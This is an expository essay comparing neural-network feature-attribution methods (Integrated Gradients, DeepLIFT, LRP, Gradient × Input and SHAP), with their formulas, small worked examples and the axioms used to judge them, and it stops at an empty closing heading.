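# Mukund Sundararajan's Integrated Gradients compared with DeepLIFT, LRP, SHAP and other attribution methods

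## What Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP compute

Feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the features of the input. For an image classifier, the features are pixels and the prediction is the score of one class, such as "cat". For a loan model, the features might be income, age and past defaults. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature's contribution to the prediction. The number is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and SHAP are four ways to compute such a list for a neural network. All four appeared between 2015 and 2017, and they can give quite different numbers for the same prediction.

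A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result z through a nonlinear function f. A common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The gradient of the network at an input consists of one partial derivative per feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Software computes all of these derivatives in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input and multiplying by the weights and by the slope f′(z) of each nonlinearity. The slope of a ReLU is 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative.

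To credit a feature with part of the score, one has to compare the score with what it would have been without the feature, but most networks cannot run with an input left out. The usual substitute is a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, suggests a black image for vision networks and an all-zero vector for text, and advises checking that the network's score at the baseline is close to zero. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the baseline value is also a legitimate input value, so a pixel that really is black looks the same as a missing one. With a black baseline, IG and DeepLIFT give such a pixel zero attribution whatever the network does with it.

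A natural requirement, called completeness, is that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input x minus the output at the baseline x′. If the score is 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a black baseline image, the pixel attributions must add up to 0.8. The DeepLIFT paper calls this property summation-to-delta, game theorists call it efficiency, and the SHAP paper has a version named local accuracy.

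### Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

For a linear model attribution is easy. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar does far more in the second investment. But a person who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second will end up with $115,000, and $105,000 of it comes from the first. Slope times amount gives that answer, and slope alone does not. Gradient × Input carries the same product over to a neural network:

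attribution of feature i = xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a network, though, the slope varies from point to point, so the slope at the input may have little to do with the output's change from its baseline value.

IG replaces the single slope with an average. It takes the gradient at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages, and multiplies by the feature's change:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

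where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness then follows from calculus. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the partial derivative. Adding up the IG of every feature integrates that rate along the whole line, which gives F(x) − F(x′).

For most networks the integral has no closed form, so programs use a sum over m evenly spaced points:

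IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With m = 1 and a zero baseline, IG uses only the gradient at the input and reduces to Gradient × Input, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to raise m if they do not. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, any gap between the two equals the numerical error of the integral summed over all features. Errors of opposite sign in different features can cancel, so a small gap is weaker evidence that any one feature's attribution is accurate.

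### DeepLIFT and LRP

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, wanted the benefit of a baseline without the repeated gradients. Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline (their "reference"), and records the value of every unit in both runs. It then works backward from the output, using "multipliers" where ordinary backpropagation uses derivatives. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that caused it. Through a weighted sum it is just the weight; the bias is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the difference. Through a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule sets it to the ratio of changes:

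m = (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄)

where z̄ is the value of z in the baseline run. Multipliers combine as derivatives do, by multiplying along each path from a feature to the output and adding up the paths. The feature's attribution is its combined multiplier times its change from the baseline. When z and z̄ nearly coincide the ratio becomes unstable, and the ordinary derivative takes its place. The same paper has a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

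LRP is older and has no explicit baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a conservation constraint, which leaves room for many formulas. A quantity called relevance starts at the output, where it equals the score, and moves down through the network so that every layer holds the same total. In the ε-rule, the member of the family that Ancona and colleagues analysed, unit j passes to each unit i below it the share

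Rᵢ←ⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε) × Rⱼ

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the total input to unit j, including the bias. The small number ε has the same sign as zⱼ and keeps the denominator away from zero. Each lower unit adds up the shares it receives, and the process repeats down to the input.

The ε-rule meets the constraint only approximately. The bias bⱼ is in the denominator, but no lower unit receives its share, so the shares add up to Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ) when ε is negligible. Bach and colleagues describe the difference as relevance that the bias absorbs or injects. They also propose an αβ-rule, which weights positive and negative inputs separately, so "LRP" does not specify a calculation unless the rule is named.

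### The Shapley value and SHAP

SHAP comes from game theory. Suppose a group of players earns a joint payoff, and v(S) is what any subgroup S would earn by itself. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over all the orders in which the players can arrive. Say A alone earns 4, B alone earns nothing, and the two together earn 10. If A arrives first, A adds 4 and B adds 6; if B arrives first, B adds 0 and A adds 10. The Shapley values are 7 for A and 3 for B. For n players the same average is

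φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every group S that leaves out player i. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

SHAP treats a model's features as the players in a game, so it needs a payoff v(S) for each subset S of features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. With no features this is the average prediction, and with all of them it is the prediction itself, f(x). SHAP values therefore add up to f(x) minus the average prediction, and this average takes the place of the output at a baseline. These conditional expectations are hard to estimate, so Lundberg and Lee's practical methods usually assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones from background data.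 Deep SHAP, the version for neural networks, computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and passes them back layer by layer with DeepLIFT's multipliers.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a simpler variant, Baseline Shapley, that needs no data distribution. It defines v(S) as the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and every other feature takes its baseline value. Baseline Shapley is the easiest Shapley method to compare with IG and DeepLIFT because it starts from the same two points, the input and the baseline. IG is also connected to game theory through an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities.

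### One form for the backward methods

DeepLIFT and LRP look like separate inventions. Ancona and colleagues proved that both are ordinary backpropagation with one ingredient exchanged. The derivative of the output with respect to a feature is a sum over all the paths that lead from that feature to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) at the nonlinearities it crosses. Put some other factor g in place of f′(z) and the sum becomes a modified gradient. The methods then differ in the factor, and in what multiplies the result:

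| Method | Multiplies | Factor at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | the input, xᵢ | f′(z) |
| ε-LRP | the input, xᵢ | f(z)/z |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | the change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) |
| IG | the change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ | f′(z), with the whole gradient averaged along the line |

The proof for ε-LRP (Proposition 1) ignores the small ε and goes layer by layer. The output unit starts with relevance f(z) and passes the share xᵢwᵢ/z × f(z) to unit i. This share equals the unit's value xᵢ times the weight wᵢ times the new factor f(z)/z. One layer further down, xᵢ is itself the output of a nonlinearity, and dividing it by its own incoming sum gives the next factor of the same kind. DeepLIFT (Proposition 2) needs less proof because its multipliers already follow a chain rule and the Rescale rule supplies the factor. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages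 of LRP attributions* (2025) still treats LRP rules as modified gradients.

IG fits the table only loosely because it averages at a different stage from DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's ratio of changes is exactly the average slope of f between z̄ and z, so DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity and then multiplies the averages together. IG multiplies the true slopes together at each point on the line and then averages the products. The two methods agree exactly when there is a single nonlinearity, but generally differ when there are several in sequence, because a product of averages is not generally the average of the products. Ancona and colleagues therefore describe DeepLIFT as a one-step approximation to IG.

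### One ReLU with a bias

Shrikumar and colleagues used the example of a single unit with a bias of −10, f(x) = ReLU(x − 10). When the input goes from the baseline of 0 to 12, the output rises from 0 to 2.

Gradient × Input multiplies the slope at x = 12, which is 1, by the input and attributes 12 to x. This is six times the output of 2, and the difference is the bias of −10. ε-LRP also attributes 12 to x. The unit has relevance 2 and an incoming sum of 2, so x receives 12/2 × 2 = 12 and the bias receives −10/2 × 2 = −10.

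For DeepLIFT, the incoming sum rises from −10 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/12. Multiplying it by the input change of 12 gives an attribution of 2. On IG's line from 0 to 12, the slope is 0 for the first ten units and 1 for the last two. The average slope is therefore 2/12, and the attribution is also 2. Baseline Shapley has only one feature to add, so it gives f(12) − f(0) = 2. The attribution from SHAP itself depends on the data. If half the inputs are 0 and half are 12, the average prediction is 1 and SHAP gives x an attribution of 2 − 1 = 1.

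Gradient × Input's score of 12 is part of a correct decomposition, 12 − 10 = 2, and someone who wants the bias listed as a contributor may even prefer it. But a heatmap of the input has no place for the bias, and the score jumps at the threshold. Gradient × Input gives 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. DeepLIFT and IG give 0.01 at x = 10.01.

The same unit shows why the number of steps in IG matters. With m = 20, four of the twenty points lie beyond the kink, so the sum is 12 × 4/20 = 2.4, which is 20% above the correct attribution of 2. With m = 100, the sum is 2.04. The completeness check catches the error at m = 20.

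### When the methods coincide

Some of these agreements are general. ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input whenever all the nonlinearities are ReLUs, with or without biases (the first half of Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 3), because a ReLU's ratio f(z)/z and slope f′(z) are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z. The second half of the proposition covers networks with no biases and with nonlinearities that satisfy f(0) = 0, such as ReLU and the S-shaped function tanh. In these networks, a zero baseline makes every unit's reference value zero, so DeepLIFT's ratio of changes reduces to f(z)/z and DeepLIFT equals ε-LRP.

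In a ReLU network without biases, IG with a zero baseline also equals Gradient × Input. Multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies the value of every unit by α, so no ReLU switches on or off between zero and the input. The gradient is therefore constant along that line, and its average equals its value at the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved this for a broader class of networks, including those with max pooling (layers that keep the largest of several values). They also trained three standard image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50, with and without biases. With biases, Gradient × Input was a poor approximation of IG, differing from it by 79.0%, 97.8% and 93.8% on average. Without biases, the differences were 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, and what remained was numerical error in IG. Removing the biases lowered top-5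 accuracy (how often the right label is among the network's five best guesses) by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

With other nonlinearities, the methods can give different attributions. The sigmoid function equals ½ at z = 0, so f(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01, the ε-LRP factor is about 50 if ε is negligible, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP then concentrates its attribution on a few features.

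DeepLIFT can violate completeness when a network multiplies activations, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). With a zero baseline and an input of x₁ = 3, x₂ = 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. If the backward pass uses the product's ordinary derivative, DeepLIFT assigns 2 to each feature, for a total of 4 instead of 2. IG assigns 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, which add up to 2.

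### What each method costs

Gradient × Input and ε-LRP need one forward and one backward pass per input. DeepLIFT adds a forward pass on the baseline, which many inputs can share. IG needs a gradient for every step, so the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, an open-source attribution library, lists its computation as the number of steps times the number of examples. Processing the steps in batches takes less time but the same amount of computation.

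The number of steps needed varies considerably between networks. Hesse and colleagues found that IG converged after about 128 steps on ImageNet classifiers. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026), which divides an image network's output change among internal paths, integration error was negligible at 64 steps. Language networks tend to need more. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system, which they attributed to its strong nonlinearity. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen, after testing nine settings between 100 and 1,500. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. The advice of 20 to 300 steps is therefore a starting point for current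 language models, and the completeness check is needed to tell whether more steps are required.

The main practical argument for the backward rules is that they save computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes a tradeoff in which LRP is efficient but can break axioms that IG satisfies.

Exact Shapley values take far more computation because they require the model's output for every subset of the features, which means 1,024 evaluations for ten features and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Sampling a few random orders of the features reduces the number, but a single order still takes 10,000 evaluations on that image. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on sampled subsets. They used 50,000 samples to explain a classifier of handwritten digits. Kernel SHAP needs only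 the model's outputs, so it can explain an ensemble of decision trees, to which IG does not apply because the ensemble has no useful gradient.

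## Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Nobody knows the true attributions for a real network, so when methods disagree it is hard to tell which is right. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or unnatural test inputs. They argued instead from axioms, properties that every attribution method should have, and used two of them, sensitivity and implementation invariance, to criticize the older methods.

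Sensitivity(a) requires that when an input and its baseline differ in a single feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for any two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs, however differently they compute them.

The abstract of the 2017 paper says that most known methods do not satisfy the axioms, meaning that each breaks at least one. Plain gradients break Sensitivity(a), as do DeconvNets and Guided Backpropagation, two variants of backpropagation that discard negative signals at each ReLU. According to the paper, DeepLIFT and LRP satisfy Sensitivity(a) but break implementation invariance. This is correct for DeepLIFT, but for LRP it depends on the rule. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP breaks Sensitivity(a) and satisfies implementation invariance.

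### A saturated network

The paper's example for Sensitivity(a) is the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which has one feature and one ReLU. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then saturates at 1. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output by 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the gradient and Gradient × Input both give x an attribution of 0.

The slope along IG's line from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives x an attribution of 1. DeepLIFT gets the same answer from the two end points alone. The sum inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio of the output change to the input change is ½. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, which gives x an attribution of ½ × 2 = 1. Both results follow from completeness, because the only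 feature that changes must receive the whole change in output.

ε-LRP gives 0. At x = 2 the hidden ReLU has the value 0, so it contributes nothing to the output of 1, and the constant 1 in the formula, which is a bias, absorbs all the relevance. Leaving the bias out of the denominator does not help, because the only remaining contribution is still zero. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with solving the sensitivity problem "by employing a baseline", but the ε-rule never runs the network on a baseline and has no way to detect that the hidden unit used to be on.

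DeconvNets and Guided Backpropagation instead fail sensitivity because they discard negative signals when propagating back through a ReLU. In the network ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), raising x₂ from 0 to 1 while x₁ stays at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Because x₂ enters with a minus sign, the signal that travels back to ReLU(x₂) is negative, so both methods give x₂ zero attribution at every input.

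### Why ratios of changes depend on the implementation

Networks that compute the same function have the same partial derivatives, and the chain rule guarantees that backpropagation finds them whatever intermediate quantities each network uses. Gradient × Input and IG use nothing else about the network, so they satisfy implementation invariance.

DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of changes along the same paths, without such a guarantee. The 2017 paper expresses this as an inequality: the change in f divided by the change in g need not equal (change in f / change in h) × (change in h / change in g). As written, this is a slip, because the change in h cancels and the two sides are equal, so ratios do compose in a network with one feature.

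With more than one feature, completeness does not uniquely determine the multipliers. If two features change by Δx₁ and Δx₂, their multipliers must satisfy m₁Δx₁ + m₂Δx₂ = ΔF, which many pairs do. The pair that DeepLIFT finds depends on where the network adds the features and where it applies its nonlinearities. Partial derivatives do not have this ambiguity, because each is defined by changing one feature while holding the others fixed.

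### Two networks for one function

The paper's appendix has a pair of networks that show this:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in where they subtract 1. If x₁ is at least 1, subtracting before or after the inner ReLU gives the same result. If x₁ is below 1, the sum inside the outer ReLU is zero or negative in both networks, so both output 0. Therefore f and g are the same function. Their output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

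Along IG's straight-line path, the features are 3α and α, and the output stays at 0 until α = ½. After that the gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient is therefore (½, −½), which gives attributions of 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for both networks.

In DeepLIFT, the inner ReLUs of f pass on the changes of 3 and 1 unaltered. The outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is ½, which halves the contributions to 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the 1 is subtracted inside x₁'s ReLU, whose input goes from −1 to 2 and whose output goes from 0 to 2, a ratio of ⅔. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1. So x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ = 2 and x₂ gets −1, because the threshold in g reduces only x₁'s contribution.

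| Method | Attributions in f | Attributions in g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| LRP without biases | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| ε-LRP | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that every method they tried on this pair except IG gave different attributions for f and g. This is true of DeepLIFT, and of LRP if the rule leaves biases out of the denominator. It is not true of ε-LRP, which equals Gradient × Input in a ReLU network and so is also implementation invariant. ε-LRP does break completeness here, because its attributions add up to 2 and the output rose by 1. The table also shows why Sarpong and Commey limit the equality with Gradient × Input to networks without biases. In a network with biases, the equality fails if the LRP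 rule leaves them out of the denominator.

### Inserted layers and regrouped products

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) show a much larger effect in the image classifier VGG19 than in the two small networks. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head (the last layers, which turn image features into class scores), so that the other three photographs could not affect its score. Then they inserted an extra linear layer before the head. Most of the new units reproduce values that the head would have computed anyway. Two more units add up the activations from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, and the next layer cancels them.

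The LRP heatmap changes even though the function does not. Rao and colleagues used the z⁺-rule, which shares relevance only among positive contributions. It counts the unit with the plus sign and ignores the one with the minus sign, so nearly all the relevance goes to photographs that have no influence on the score. Under the ε-rule, the two units would cancel in the backward pass as well. No one would build such a layer by accident, so the example shows how far LRP can go wrong under some rules but gives little evidence of how often it does.

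Multiplication gives a more natural case. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* considers the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, then x₃ gets 12, and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), then x₁ gets 12, and x₂ and x₃ get 6 each. IG with a zero baseline gives each feature 8 in both cases.

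Attention layers contain such a product, of three matrices called queries, keys and values. The same paper reports an experiment on two small attention networks, trained to recognise handwritten digits, that shared weights and differed only in which pair of matrices they multiplied first. The correlation between the two networks' attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for IG. The networks left out the softmax, a normalising step that standard transformers apply between the two multiplications. The softmax prevents regrouping the product, so the experiment does not carry over directly to ordinary language models.

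Deep SHAP's attributions also depend on how the function is implemented. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the three-factor product with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0. Deep SHAP gives (¼, ¼, ½) or (½, ¼, ¼), depending on how the factors are grouped, while Baseline Shapley applied to the whole function gives ⅓ to each. The Shapley value's guarantees hold for each component, but not for the result of chaining the components together. Kernel SHAP avoids this problem because it uses only the model's outputs.

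### Should equivalent networks get equal attributions?

The 2017 paper's argument for implementation invariance has three premises. First, attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that does not mention hidden units. Second, equivalent networks give the same output for every input, so a feature should get the same credit in both. Third, training may settle on either of two equivalent networks depending on its random starting point, and the explanations should not differ for that reason.

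Someone who wants to know how a network computes its answer can reject the first premise. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, including two of LRP's inventors, Alexander Binder and Wojciech Samek, take roughly this position in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. They write that rule-based methods explain predictions "from a message-passing point of view", which depends on the network's structure by design. On this view, DeepLIFT's different attributions for f and g are both correct, because the threshold applies to x₁ alone in g and to the sum in f.

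This is a fair reply for DeepLIFT, but it works less well for some LRP rules. In Rao and colleagues' altered network, a faithful account of the computation would include both of the cancelling units, but the z⁺-rule drops one. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tested whether heatmaps change when the parameters of a network's later layers are randomised. DeepLIFT was the only modified-backpropagation method to pass, and LRP was among those that failed. A heatmap that barely responds to the later layers describes their computation poorly. Any such method also gives only one number per input feature, so a reader who sees 2 instead of 1.5 cannot tell that the placement of a threshold caused the difference.

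A more practical objection is that two trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function. The most obvious equivalences that random initialisation produces are also harmless. Reordering the hidden units, or doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU and halving the weights coming out, does not change the attributions of DeepLIFT or ε-LRP. The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks. But engineers often produce exact equivalents deliberately. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which after training only rescale and shift their inputs, and software often merges them into the neighbouring layer for speed without changing the function the network computes. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP are unaffected when two adjacent linear layers become one, but LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately can produce a different heatmap.

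Finally, implementation invariance gives a reason to distrust methods that violate it, but little reason to trust methods that satisfy it. Gradient × Input satisfies it and still fails on the saturated network. Dividing the change in output equally among all the features, whatever they do, satisfies implementation invariance, Sensitivity(a) and completeness. In the attention experiment above, IG's attributions agreed perfectly between the two networks but had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a single feature changes the output. The 2017 paper acknowledges that other methods satisfy both sensitivity and implementation invariance, and it needs further axioms to single out IG.

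### Conservation, continuity and network rewriting

LRP's developers acknowledge the problem. Pahde and colleagues cite a demonstration by Grégoire Montavon, another of LRP's inventors, in which two implementations of the same function got very different relevance scores. But the developers also value other properties, including conservation, which is LRP's layer-by-layer counterpart of completeness, and continuity, which means that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations.

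On the single unit ReLU(x − 10), the Gradient × Input score jumps at the threshold. LRP without biases assigns the whole output to x, so its attribution rises continuously from zero and always equals the output. LRP therefore satisfies both conservation and continuity on this unit, while Gradient × Input satisfies neither, although of the two, only Gradient × Input is guaranteed to be implementation invariant. IG is also continuous on this unit, but not everywhere. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, it gives all the credit to the smaller feature, so moving from (3, 3.01) to (3.01, 3) changes the attributions from (3, 0) to (0, 3).

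The proposed fix, which Pahde and colleagues call canonization, is to rewrite each network into a standard form before running LRP. They merged every batch normalisation layer into a neighbouring linear layer. In DenseNets, where a ReLU stands between the two, they first swapped the batch normalisation layer with the ReLU and adjusted the ReLU's threshold. They then compared explanations before and after canonization on 50 ImageNet classes, using several measures of quality. One was faithfulness, measured by how far the class score falls when one blurs the most relevant regions first.

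Most results improved. For DenseNet-121, faithfulness rose from 0.26 to 0.33 with one common LRP configuration and from 0.25 to 0.33 with another. It did not change for ResNet-18. For EfficientNet-B0, it fell from 0.29 to 0.20 with one configuration and rose from 0.28 to 0.30 with the other.

Canonization also removes only the differences its rules cover. Merging adjacent linear layers would undo Rao and colleagues' inserted layer, but f and g have no batch normalisation or consecutive linear layers to merge, so DeepLIFT would still attribute 1.5 to x₁ in one and 2 in the other. For transformers, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* suggests treating whole attention blocks as single units, but does not test this.

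### Shifting the inputs

IG has a related weakness. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They made a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They adjusted the biases in its first layer to cancel the shift exactly, so both networks have the same hidden unit values, predictions and gradients.

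Gradient × Input changed because it multiplies an unchanged gradient by a different pixel value, and LRP changed for the same reason. IG changed when the baseline was the zero vector in both networks, but stayed the same when the baseline was a black image (one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data). In the shifted encoding a zero vector is a white image, so IG gives zero attribution to the digit's white strokes.

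Strictly speaking, this does not violate implementation invariance. The two networks receive different numbers for the same picture, so they are different functions, and Kindermans and colleagues proposed a separate axiom, input invariance, for this case. They also added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases to compensate. The checkerboard then appeared in IG's heatmap for every baseline they tried, including black.

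The problem is the choice of baseline, not IG's formula. If the baseline shifts by the same amount as the data, the whole line from baseline to input shifts with it and the gradients along it stay the same, so IG does not change for any shift, including a checkerboard. Filling an image with the lowest pixel value fails because the result is no longer the old black image plus the checkerboard. Sundararajan and Najmi's axioms include the corrected requirement that changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, should not alter its attribution, provided the baseline is converted too. IG and Baseline Shapley both satisfy it. In practice, the conversion is easy to forget. Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before passing the image to the network, so a baseline of zeros represents a uniform image of that colour, not a black one.

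## Two extensions of the Shapley value: Integrated Gradients and SHAP

SHAP and IG both come from game theory. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP as unifying six earlier methods, which did not include IG: DeepLIFT, LRP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one input) and three that already used Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues identified IG with Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Cost sharing divides the total cost of a service among users who demand different amounts of it. In IG, the cost corresponds to the network's output, the demands to the features, and zero demand to the baseline.

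The original Shapley value covers only players who either join or stay out. When players can instead demand any amount, the Shapley value can be extended in more than one way. Baseline Shapley corresponds to the extension economists call Shapley-Shubik, and IG to Aumann-Shapley. The original Shapley value is the only method that satisfies four axioms: completeness, linearity (the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their attributions), symmetry, and dummy (a feature that the model never uses gets zero). Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features vary continuously.

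### Along the edges or across the diagonal

With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Baseline Shapley uses the two routes between them along the edges, one changing x₁ first and the other changing x₂ first. Each feature gets the output change that occurs while that feature changes, averaged over the two routes. With n features, the rectangle becomes an n-dimensional box with n! such routes. IG uses only the diagonal from the baseline to the input, along which all the features change together.

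Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two by dividing each feature's change into m equal steps and treating each step as a separate player. Each ordering of the steps traces a staircase through a grid, and a feature's attribution is the sum of its steps' Shapley values. With m = 1, the staircases run along the edges, changing one feature completely before the next. As m grows, almost all of them run close to the diagonal, which is IG's path, so for a smooth function the Shapley value approaches IG. For example, x₁²·x₂ rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The attribution of x₁ is 1/2 with one step per feature, 7/12 with two and 0.65 with ten, approaching IG's value of 2/3.

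*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses such a grid to explain which changes would most improve a model's decision, for example on a loan application. It applies the grid to the part of the output change that comes from interactions between features. On a German credit dataset, the resulting feature ranking differed in 12.3% of cases from the ranking produced by splitting each interaction equally.

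### Who gets the credit for a minimum?

The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of its two features, so it rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG follows the straight line between these points, where x₁ is always the smaller feature, so the gradient and the attributions are both (1, 0). Baseline Shapley changes one feature at a time and averages over the two possible orders. In each order, the first change has no effect because the other feature is still 0, and the second change raises the function from 0 to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the orders, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2).

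DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same answer as IG, and Shrikumar and colleagues regard that answer as a defect of both. They warn that IG "can still give highly misleading results", since a reader who sees (1, 0) would not learn that the output depends on both features. Their RevealCancel rule corrects this. A network can compute the minimum as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and at (1, 3) the ReLU receives +1 from x₁ and −3 from x₂. RevealCancel treats the positive and the negative contributions as two players and computes their Shapley values:

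- If the positive part arrives first, it raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1, and the negative part then takes it back to 0.
- If the negative part arrives first, the output stays at 0 throughout.

The averages are +1/2 for the positive part and −1/2 for the negative part. The formula subtracts the ReLU, so x₁ gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and x₂ gets −(−1/2) = 1/2.

RevealCancel matches Baseline Shapley here because each player contains a single feature. In a larger network it pools the positive contributions to a unit into one player and the negative ones into another, so it only approximates the Shapley value. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer Rescale in some cases. If a unit stays below its threshold because its input is only noise, Rescale gives that input no credit, while RevealCancel may credit positive and negative parts that cancel out.

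Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same input of (1, 3) and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". I think they are right about this function. x₁ is the bottleneck, since a small change in x₂ would not affect the output, but removing either feature would reduce the output to 0. A misprint has confused the comparison. For an input of (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, but by their own definition an absent feature takes its baseline value of 0, which gives 1/2 each. The printed numbers result from leaving an absent feature out of the minimum.

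### Do the values in between count?

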